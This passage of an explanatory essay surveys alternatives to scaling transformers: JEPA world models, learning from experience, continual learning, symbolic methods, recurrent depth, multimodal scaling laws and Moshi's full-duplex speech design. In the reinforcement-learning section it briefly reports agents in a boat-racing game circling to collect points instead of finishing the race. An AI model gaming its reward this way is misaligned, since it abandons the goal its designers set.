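The most substantial follow-up came in October. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They fitted the prediction error to training compute, C:

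L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

This resembles the Chinchilla law, except that the exponent changes as compute grows. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models well. With the published constants for real-robot footage, increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^22 operations eliminates about three quarters of the error that training can remove. By the largest run, only 2 or 3% of the remaining error is removable, so more compute would help very little with the same data and recipe. However, training the model to predict further ahead lowered the error that more compute can't remove.

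On a real robot arm, Zholus and colleagues set RoboJEPA beside two vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements:

| | Goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

They warn that the comparison isn't fair because the goals and training differed. They suspect that the π models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in those models' robot data. The 27% is still informative because RoboJEPA had no photographs of intermediate stages, and without them even a much larger model usually failed at pick-and-place. Planning also took several seconds on multiple GPUs.

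Both the encoder and the predictor in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. RoboJEPA's predictor is a transformer with interleaved tokens and a key-value cache, and the predictor in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), a JEPA design from November, is also a transformer. LeCun's results therefore support a different training objective for the same kind of network and are not evidence against the transformer. The main argument presented for RoboJEPA is a scaling law.

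JEPA also combines easily with the models it is supposed to replace. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model, and the combined model got leading results for its size on questions about videos. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) added JEPA-style prediction to a vision-language-action model. The resulting model only matched π0.5 at picking up a banana, with about 50% success, but unlike π0.5, it tried again after a failed grasp.

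The scaling side's best reply is that world models are far behind. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need much more data, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is harder to collect than text. Nobody has shown a JEPA model that can write software or prove theorems, so JEPA's advantage is limited to perception and control for now.

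### Do language models form world models anyway?

LeCun's argument would be much weaker if predicting the next token already taught a model how the world works. The Othello study is the best small-scale evidence that it can. The researchers trained a network on lists of moves, then trained simple classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. This shows that the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves, and that the classifiers hadn't just found a coincidental pattern.

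The New York study is the best evidence against relying on transformers and more compute alone. Its transformers had learned an impossible street map, and they became much less accurate when researchers added detours.

These results are compatible. Next-token training rewards whatever predicts the data. In Othello, keeping track of the board may be the easiest way to predict legal moves, while a patchwork of familiar routes can be enough for ordinary taxi directions. The test is how a model handles situations that its training data didn't cover. The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce an accurate world model but doesn't guarantee one. Both used small models trained on one narrow kind of sequence, so they can't show how good the world models inside today's largest systems are.

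The same doubt applies to systems called "world models". Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an interactive scene, but agents can use it for only a few minutes and can't do much beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, concedes that Genie 3 and its own video model show "what a viewer would see, not what is". JEPA models also accumulate errors when they predict many steps ahead.

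Rich Sutton thinks the whole field is not ambitious enough. In a July 2026 talk, which 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he said that treating a world model as a simulator of low-level physics is extremely narrow. He thinks a world model should answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" By that standard, a language model may be closer to having a world model than a video generator is.

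### Learning without human examples

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to build superintelligence from reinforcement learning without imitating any human data. He worked on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

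Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation can make a model competent at what people already do, but that new theorems and technologies aren't in the human record, and developers have nearly used up the best human data. An agent that learns from its own actions produces new data, which gets better as the agent does. Silver and Sutton want such agents to have one continuous stream of experience lasting years. Rewards would come from measurable consequences, such as exam results for a tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant, because human judges can't reward a strategy if they don't see its value.

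Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that a system can learn from experience, but weaker evidence that it can do without human data, since AlphaProof started with human proofs.

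Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning mastered Go, StarCraft and poker but didn't carry over from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They think agents that can use computers, together with rewards that adapt to a user's goals, will change that. But rewards are easy to get wrong. *Transformer* describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, in which agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A health assistant that maximised step counts could fail in a similar way.

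Developers of language models already use reinforcement learning, and they can reasonably argue that starting with human text is more efficient because it gives a model broad knowledge before its first practice task. Learning from scratch can take an enormous amount of experience. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, and it still makes strange mistakes. The strongest recent results in mathematics came from models trained on human text and then with reinforcement learning. Ineffable had no product by July 2026, so its purer form of reinforcement learning remains untested outside settings like games.

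Silver's programme doesn't require a new core network. He and Sutton write that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. The programme doesn't reject compute either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google's infrastructure.

### Learning after release

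A model's parameters normally stay fixed once people start using it. Jerry Tworek has changed his mind and now thinks this is the central problem. At OpenAI he was among the firmest believers in reinforcement learning, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (机器之心, 2026) summarises an interview in which they give their views.

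Tworek argues that researchers decide which abilities they want, design training tasks for them, and then measure the model's progress on similar tasks. Scores go up, but users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody anticipated. When the model fails, it depends on people to collect examples and retrain it.

There are already two ways to teach a released model something new, and Tworek finds both inadequate. One is to put the information in the prompt. This works immediately and doesn't change the model's parameters, but the prompt has limited space, and the model loses the information when the conversation ends. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

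The other is to continue training. The trouble is that the same parameters store many different things, so an update that improves the model's answers about a new software library may damage its French. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that it is worse in larger models. Mixing old material in with the new helps. So does low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers freeze a large matrix of weights, W, and train two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses

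W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone can remove the addition. But it doesn't make a model learn continuously, because somebody still has to choose the data and run the training.

Tworek wants the network's design to include a learning mechanism that selects which experiences to keep and integrates them with existing knowledge. He doesn't think reinforcement learning alone can do this. People learn to kick a ball by trial and error, but they learn mathematics largely by reading and thinking, often with no apparent reward. His proposal describes what a solution should do but doesn't yet provide one. Core Automation says the next design needn't abandon the transformer entirely.

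In July 2026, Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The lab is named after Sutton's OaK design, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would set itself small problems, learn a skill for solving each one, and then plan in terms of those skills instead of individual movements. Sutton admits that nobody can build it yet and that AGI may take another five, ten or even twenty years.

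In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm resets a few little-used units throughout training. His claim seems optimistic, because the published work on the algorithm deals mainly with the opposite problem, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

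Defenders of current models can point out that a system can learn without changing its weights. It can keep notes, search its old conversations and save its reasoning, and Astra's gain from its ARC-AGI-3 adapter shows how much this can help. Silver and Sutton themselves count adapting within the context as learning from experience. Notes probably aren't enough for skills that people find hard to write down. Tworek wouldn't call it learning, but a system that combined good notes with frequent retraining might still satisfy most users.

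### Adding explicit symbols

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit structures, such as programs, logical rules or graphs of concepts. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes. He believes that a language model alone can only recombine what it has stored, and that to produce truly new ideas, a system needs concepts it can revise after training.

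The evidence from Cao's company is thin so far. The company reports that its platform designed a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet with a layered structure modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar-looking design. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades, so both systems may have drawn on existing work. Cao's stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with language models' recent contributions to open problems in mathematics.

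There is better evidence that symbolic methods save money. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each example input into the correct output, on the principle that the simplest program that fits is probably the right rule. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

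That is a useful gain for almost no extra computing, but the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Its success doesn't settle the argument, because Faisal credits symbolic reasoning for part of the year's progress. The main disagreement is over who should supply the symbols. Cao and Gary Marcus want designers to build them in, while the scaling side expects a trained model to write a program when it needs one. Current models routinely do this, so a separate symbolic module looks less necessary than it did a few years ago. AlexNot doesn't propose a return to purely symbolic AI either.

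### The objection to the transformer itself

Anil objects that a token's vector goes through the network's layers only once. There are usually a few dozen to a hundred layers, and hard problems may need more consecutive steps than that. Google DeepMind's paper *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, which 字母榜 summarises, makes a related point about tracking a changing situation.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups and starts swapping them. If the model computes the ball's position after the first swap in layer 10, later tokens can use that result only in layer 11 and above, because information inside the network only moves up. A model that follows the swaps one at a time needs a higher layer for each swap, and eventually it runs out of layers. It can avoid this by writing down where the ball is, since the written token is fed back in at the bottom layer. Anil considers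 reasoning tokens an inefficient workaround of this kind, because the model has to produce them one by one.

Pathway, a company that builds what it calls post-transformer models, has the most concrete alternative. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a Pathway model with 150 million parameters that solves grid puzzles without writing any reasoning. It reads the examples one by one and updates a memory, S, each time:

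S_t = U(S_(t−1), D_t)

D_t is the latest example and U is the learned update rule. The model then turns the new puzzle into an internal state, H, and runs that state through the same function, F, as many times as it needs before producing an answer:

H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S)

Pathway's BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $0.0007 each. GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at about 57 times the cost, or 11 times after OpenAI cut its prices. However, Pathway trained BDH-CQ specifically on puzzles of this type, while GPT-5.6 Luna is a general-purpose model.

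Engdahl and colleagues also tested where the model fails. After examples with two to four bars, it could sort five bars by length almost perfectly, but it solved only 8 of 24 puzzles with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding an eight-bar example raised the score on a comparable set of eight-bar puzzles from 0 to 13 out of 24. So repeating a computation internally didn't by itself give the model a general method for sorting. Its parameters also stay fixed during use, so it doesn't solve Tworek's problem. Because Pathway keeps the details of the design secret and didn't report results for a transformer trained on the same puzzles, outsiders can't tell how much of the efficiency comes from the new network.

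OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, in June 2026 to lead its architecture research, so it evidently considers the core network worth revisiting. Google had paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought him back. His move to OpenAI shows that he also sees room for improvement there, but not that he expects to abandon attention. Astra's recurrent depth suggests that OpenAI can address part of Anil's complaint by modifying a transformer.

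### Which objections are about the transformer?

| Objection | What it would change | New core network needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Models should predict representations (LeCun) | Training objective | No: the leading JEPA models are transformers |
| Models should learn from their own experience (Silver) | Source of training data | No |
| Models should keep learning after release (Tworek, Sutton) | Training, and perhaps how the network stores knowledge | Unclear |
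| Models need explicit symbols (Cao, Marcus) | Components around or inside the model | Not necessarily |
| Models have too little depth and track changes poorly (Anil, Pathway) | Core network | Yes, or at least a modified transformer |

LeCun's and Silver's arguments are about training. If they are right, the result could still be a very large transformer, only trained differently. That would refute the claim that scaling language models is enough, but it wouldn't show that the transformer has to be replaced. The objection about symbols is mostly about how a system's parts are arranged.

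Frozen weights are harder to classify. Developers could update a transformer every night, so freezing is their choice rather than a property of the architecture. But they freeze models partly because updates cause forgetting. If better training methods can prevent that, Tworek's objection belongs with LeCun's and Silver's. If forgetting persists whenever a network stores everything in the same shared weights, his objection is to the design, though it would also apply to most other neural networks.

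## Does general intelligence need several senses working at once?

LeCun also thinks text carries too little information about the world for a system to become intelligent by reading it. If he is right, an AGI will have to learn from sight, and perhaps from sound and touch. But that wouldn't mean it has to see, hear and act at the same time.

A chatbot that accepts photographs already has several modalities. A stronger requirement is receiving them simultaneously, as when someone sees a glass break and hears the crash at the same time. Acting while receiving input, as when someone lunges for a glass as it falls, is a much stronger requirement than just having several modalities. Evidence that images are useful in training supports the need for several modalities, but it has almost no bearing on whether general intelligence requires acting while receiving input.

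A system might need senses to become intelligent but not to stay intelligent. Someone who goes blind at forty keeps their general intelligence. Similarly, a model could learn from millions of hours of video and then work entirely in text.

### How many bytes does a child see?

LeCun's best-known argument compares a child with a language model. He went through the calculation in a 2024 interview, which appears in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*:

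1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
2. The optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second.
3. The child has therefore received 57.6 million × 20 million ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes through vision.
4. A large language model learns from about 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10^13 bytes.

That gives the child about 58 times as much data. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives a version of the comparison in which LeCun rounds the ratio to 50. It derives the 20 megabytes per second from two eyes, with a million nerve fibres in each and ten bytes per second per fibre. LeCun adds that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text, which is also correct at 250 words a minute.

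The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. In the 2026 version, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the text on the internet and what a four-year-old has seen each come to about 10^14 bytes. That implies the optic nerves carry only about 1.7 megabytes per second. The estimate for the eyes has fallen more than tenfold from the earlier version and the one for text has risen fivefold, so the child no longer comes out ahead.

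The lower rate is probably closer to the truth. *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) mentions in passing an estimate of 10^7 bits per second for all the senses together, which is lower still:

| | Rate | Child by age four | Text | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 20 MB/s | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 58 |
| LeCun, 2026 | 1.7 MB/s (implied) | 10^14 bytes | 10^14 bytes | 1 |
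| All senses, 10^7 bits/s | 1.25 MB/s | 7 × 10^13 bytes | 10^14 bytes | 0.7 |

Even equal totals would be striking, because the child needed only four years. But the comparison means little if bytes are a poor measure of information. Fridman objected in the interview that language is already highly compressed. By LeCun's 2024 figures, an hour spent looking at a white wall counts as 72 gigabytes and the sentence "the stove is hot" as 16 bytes, though most parents would consider the sentence more useful to their child.

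LeCun accepts that video is redundant and considers this an advantage, according to Le. A system learns by predicting one part of its input from the rest, which works only if the parts have something in common. It can't compress random noise or learn anything from it. This is a good reply, but it undermines the byte-count calculation, because counting bytes doesn't measure predictable structure any better than it measures information.

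Measured in words instead of bytes, the model gets far more data than a child. Frank (2023) estimates that children hear at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. LeCun's 10^13 tokens are roughly 7.5 × 10^12 words, about 125,000 times as many. LeCun credits the senses for children's ability to learn from so few words, but the reason could equally be a better learning algorithm or structure that evolution built into the brain. Vision can't be the whole explanation, because a child who is blind from birth receives almost none of LeCun's 10^15 bytes and still learns to talk and reason, without hearing thousands of times more words than other children.

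The sensory-data argument supports learning from more than text but doesn't favor any particular sense. It also doesn't support live perception, since a developer could store the data and train on it later.

### Learning by watching and by acting

The argument from embodiment is separate from the one about byte counts. LeCun believes that intelligence "cannot appear without some grounding in some reality", though he allows that the reality could be a simulation. He cites Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and integrals are easy for computers, while things people do without thinking are hard. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. LeCun's explanation is that people try out actions in a mental model of the world before they move, and that little of this model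 comes from language.

In the same interview, LeCun said that language models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan", but models have since helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The argument about driving and dishwashers has held up better. This contrast suggests that physical skill depends on physical experience, while much abstract reasoning doesn't.

A more specific argument is that observation alone, however much of it there is, often can't show what causes what. Suppose a child notices that the curtains move whenever the window rattles. The window might be moving the curtains, or the wind might be moving both, and the child could watch all day without finding out which. The child can find out by shaking the window by hand on a calm day. Statisticians distinguish the probability that the curtains move when someone *sees* the window rattle from the probability that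 they move when someone *makes* it rattle, and observation alone often can't determine the second.

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the classic experiment on acting and seeing in 1963. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a kind of carousel inside a striped cylinder. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop, while those that were carried learned this only after about two days of moving freely. This is good evidence that kittens need to move themselves to learn visually guided movement, but it may not extend to intelligence in general.

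Learning about causes also doesn't require continuous action. A coding agent can change one line, run the program and read the error message, which is an intervention followed by an observation. It learns what the line did even though it perceives nothing while it writes. An agent needs to perceive and act at the same time when the situation keeps changing as it acts, as when catching a ball or calming an angry customer.

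The best argument for receiving several senses together is that their timing carries information. A child who hears a crash exactly as a glass hits the floor can connect the two without anybody naming either. A video with a soundtrack also preserves this timing, and a turn-based model could learn the connection from the recording. The argument therefore supports a need for synchronised data, which is a weaker requirement than live perception.

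### How far can touch or text go?

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her language by spelling words into her hand, and Keller later earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books. Laura Bridgman, who lost both senses at about two, had learned language through touch half a century earlier. Their lives show that a person can be generally intelligent without sight or hearing from early childhood on.

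Deafblind people are a strong counterexample to the claim that AGI needs sight and sound, but they don't show that intelligence is possible without any senses or without a body. Both women had seen and heard as infants, and both had touch, which is highly interactive because exploring an object by hand means acting and perceiving together.

Language models provide a more direct test of the claim about bodies. OpenAI's Astra has no body and can take in only images and sounds besides text, yet it solves research-level mathematics and explores unfamiliar puzzle environments. But nobody can attribute these abilities to text alone, because developers increasingly train leading models on several modalities from the start.

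*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of images from the effect of the text that accompanies them. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of transformers on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text material. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received the same words in the same order with a blank token in place of each image patch. Wu and colleagues then tested both models on spatial questions posed only in text. One of the tests, Blocksworld, asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges towers of blocks.

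| | With images | With blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning, smallest model | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Spatial reasoning, largest model | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Blocksworld, largest model | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Tower-building with 5 to 12 blocks, largest model | 16.6% | 13.0% |

Training with images improved results even on a test that contained none. But increasing the size of the model trained with blank images added about 25 percentage points, while real images added only 4 to the largest model. The benefit of images also didn't grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points in the second-smallest model and only about 1.2 in two of the larger ones. These were small models, with at most 3 billion parameters active for each token, so the gap between training with real and blank images could still widen or close at larger sizes.

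This is the best evidence that text teaches a model a lot about space. LeCun could fairly answer that people who can see wrote the text. A language model can predict that a dropped cup will fall because people have seen things fall and written about it, so the model may lack knowledge that people have but don't write down.

### How much do people do at once?

Humans are the only general intelligence anyone can study, so their limits are a useful guide to how much parallel processing general intelligence needs. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second.

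Typing shows how the figure of 10 bits per second is calculated. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts which key the typist hits, because that changes the text, but not how hard. Typing, movement, perception and memory tasks all give similar rates, although they use different senses and muscles. At 10 bits per second, a record of everything a four-year-old had chosen to do while awake would fit into 72 megabytes.

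The gap between sensory input and behaviour depends on where the input is measured. The billion bits are an estimate for the receptors, mostly in the eyes, before the retina compresses their signals. An estimated 10^7 bits reach the brain. That reduces the ratio of input to behaviour from a hundred million to a million, which is still far more than a person can act on. The 10 bits describe behaviour and don't limit how much computation the brain does to produce it.

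Experiments with two tasks show more precisely where the narrowing happens. A person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Shortly after the tone, a letter appears, and they press a key to identify it. They press the key at normal speed if the letter comes a second after the tone, but late, often by a few hundred milliseconds, if it comes within about a tenth of a second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

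The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving (P), choosing (C) and moving (M), and assumes that people can make only one choice at a time. If the letter appears s milliseconds after the tone, the response time to the letter is

RT = max(P_letter, P_tone + C_tone − s) + C_letter + M_letter

Suppose that in each task, perceiving takes 150 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100. These numbers are invented but plausible. Alone, the letter task takes 450 milliseconds. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person perceives it 150 milliseconds after it appears but can't start choosing a response until 300 milliseconds, when the choice about the tone is over. The response to the letter therefore takes 600 milliseconds.

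The main reason to believe this model is that it makes an odd prediction that turned out to be right. Suppose a dimmer letter takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive. When the two tasks overlap, this should not delay the response to the letter, because the person would have been waiting anyway. A harder choice about the letter should still delay the response by the full extra time the choice takes. Harold Pashler and others found this pattern in the 1980s. It is hard to explain unless perception runs in parallel and choices are largely serial, so that people perceive the letter while they are still busy with the tone but choose their response to it afterwards.

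Practice shrinks the delay caused by doing two tasks at once. In 2001, Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that after several sessions, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no slowdown. Psychologists still disagree about whether practice removes the bottleneck or just makes the choices so short that they rarely overlap.

Conversation also depends on people planning what to say while they listen, which a strictly turn-based model can't do. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues measured the gaps between questions and answers in ten languages and found an average of about 200 milliseconds. But people take around 600 milliseconds to begin naming a picture they see, so they must start preparing an answer at least 400 milliseconds before the other person finishes, and earlier still if the answer is a whole sentence.

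The human evidence therefore supports the view that people act while taking in input, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires this. People who talk slowly aren't less intelligent. Stephen Hawking would have failed any test of conversational timing in his last years, when he could produce only a few words a minute. The evidence is also fairly encouraging for transformers. If human intelligence works with a central process that handles one thing at a time, a core network that processes one sequence of tokens isn't obviously too limited, provided the encoders around it keep processing sensory input.

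### Do modalities help or hurt one another?

Whatever AGI requires, a developer who wants one network to see, hear and read needs to know whether learning one modality damages another. The models learned from stored text, pictures and recordings, so the experiments only address having several modalities, not using them at once.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran the first large study, with more than 250 experiments and models of up to 30 billion parameters. They trained models on equal amounts of two kinds of data and fitted the average loss:

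L = ½[L₁ + L₂] − S + A/N^a + B/(D₁ + D₂)^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses predicted by the separate scaling laws for each kind of data. S is the synergy, the gain from what the two kinds have in common. The last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the number of parameters, N, and the amounts of data, D₁ and D₂, grow. Training on both kinds together is better once S exceeds the competition. The law predicted that speech and text would stop competing at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, and a model of that size trained on both did beat the models trained on each separately.

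This result was encouraging, but the formula made it likely. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the synergy is a constant. Any positive constant eventually exceeds two terms that shrink towards zero, so the law can't describe two modalities that help each other at first and compete later.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on text and images from scratch. Loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.049, compared with −0.048 for the text-only GPT-3, so adding images hardly changed how fast loss fell with more compute. They also compared transformers that take in image patches directly with transformers that have a separate vision encoder. The models without the encoder did slightly better at small sizes, and the two designs converged as the models grew, so a general-purpose transformer didn't need a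 specialised visual system in front of it.

Adding images to a model's training data leaves its language ability intact if the amount of text stays the same, but weakens it slightly if the compute budget is fixed. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that all read the same amount of text, some of which also received multimodal data. Their average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same. But to reach the same text loss as a text-only model, a model with 10% extra multimodal tokens needed about 4.7% more compute, and one with 30% extra needed 16.9% more.

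Training on images or video as well as text can make a model worse at predicting text, and captions may cause most of that damage. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 520 billion text tokens plus as many multimodal tokens. The model trained on text and silent, unlabelled video predicted web text slightly better than a text-only model did. The model trained on text and captioned images did worst, probably because captions are short and oddly written. On a less familiar collection of notes, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone, so even the video did some harm.

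LeCun co-wrote *Beyond Language Modeling*, and its results support his view that watching teaches a system about the world. Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and trained it to predict the next view. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved the model's planning more than doubling the navigation data did. In another test, the model performed almost as well when navigation data made up only 1% of the training mixture. The network was again a transformer, with no special parts for navigation.

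In 2024 LeCun called the vision extensions of language models "hacks". *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) gives his criticism some support. With a fixed amount of data, adding images late in training gave lower loss on captions but higher loss on text than mixing them in from the start. The harm to text was the same at every model size, while the advantage on captions shrank with the square root of size, so a model 100 times larger would have only a tenth of that advantage. If these trends hold above 3.5 billion parameters, the largest size tested, large models should be trained on images and text together from the start.

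Researchers have studied sound less, and the results are more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, and found that images interfere strongly with learning audio, while audio barely affects text or images. Their scaling law multiplies the amount of audio data by exp(v·h), where h is the share of images in the mixture and v measures how much images help or hurt audio learning. If v were −1 and images made up 30% of the data, each hour of audio would be worth only about 44 minutes. A developer can therefore add audio to a text-and-image model with little effect on its existing abilities, but its audio performance will suffer unless the model gets more audio data or more capacity. The benefit of repeating the same recordings mostly ends after two passes.

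Vision also needs more data relative to text as models grow. Tong and colleagues estimate that the best ratio of visual to text data would be 51 times higher for a standard transformer with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion. A developer would have to undertrain the model on vision or put far too much training into language. They reduced the mismatch with a mixture of experts, a transformer in which each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks. During training, some subnetworks came to handle mainly text and others mainly images, although nobody had assigned them these roles. More of the subnetworks in later layers handled both.

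## How can a transformer take in and send out several streams at once?

Training on several modalities doesn't teach a model to read new input while it produces output.

### Why a turn-based model is blind while it writes

In training, a turn-based model gets a complete input, M, followed by the tokens of an answer, t_1, t_2 and so on. Its loss is

−Σ ln p(t_i | M, t_1, …, t_(i−1))

M stays the same from the first answer token to the last, so the training data never includes a sound that arrives halfway through a sentence. Attention could process the extra tokens, but the format has no place for them and the model has not been trained to respond to them. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses rock paper scissors to show the problem. Both players have to reveal their choices at the same moment, but in a chat one of them always goes first.

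Voice assistants can still feel live, because most commercial ones use a voice-activity detector, a small program that detects from the sound whether someone is talking. Once the user has been silent long enough, the detector ends the turn and the software passes the recording to the model. If the user talks during the answer, the software stops playback and starts a new turn.

The detector makes these decisions with much less understanding than the model has. It can treat a pause for thought as the end of a question, or a murmured "mm-hm" as an interruption. It also responds only to sound. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to count push-ups. The assistant might answer "Sure thing!" and then stay silent because the user doesn't speak again.

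Some video systems deal with this by having the model check at short intervals whether to respond. *Aero Realtime* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that each check is still a short turn, so the model still alternates between taking in video and responding.

### Parallel streams: Moshi

Sound must be turned into vectors before a transformer can process it. An encoder can compute them directly, which preserves fine detail and works well for listening. A codec instead represents sound with tokens from a fixed list. This loses some detail, but a language model can predict these tokens just as it predicts words, so they are more convenient for speaking. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off as the central difficulty in designing codecs.

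Moshi, which the French lab Kyutai released in 2024, was the first full-duplex speech model to run in real time. Its codec, Mimi, cuts sound into 80-millisecond frames and describes each with eight tokens. One token mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other seven capture how it sounds. One voice therefore takes 100 tokens per second, while the same speech written as text takes three or four. If a large network had to produce the sound tokens one at a time, five minutes of speech would need 30,000 forward passes. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) considered this too slow for live conversation.

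They avoided this by running the large network once per frame and leaving the individual sound tokens to a small one. Each frame has 17 tokens: eight for the user's voice, eight for Moshi's voice and one for the text of what Moshi is saying. A frame goes like this:

1. The software looks up a vector for each of the previous frame's 17 tokens and adds the vectors together.
2. The core network, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, reads this sum and uses its key-value cache for the earlier frames. It produces one vector, z.
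3. From z, the model picks a text token, which is either a piece of a word or padding.
4. A six-layer transformer, the Depth Transformer, picks the eight tokens of Moshi's voice one after another, using z and the tokens it has already picked.
5. Mimi turns these tokens into sound. Meanwhile, the microphone supplies the user's eight tokens, and the cycle starts again.

If V_s stands for all the tokens of frame s, the two networks compute

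z_s = Temporal(V_0, …, V_(s−1))

scores for token k = Depth(z_s, V_(s,1), …, V_(s,k−1))

Training can keep the 17 streams distinguishable after their vectors are added together, because each stream has its own lookup table and the combined vector has thousands of entries. The core network needs to run only 12.5 times per second of audio, and Kyutai (2024) says a MacBook Pro is fast enough for this.

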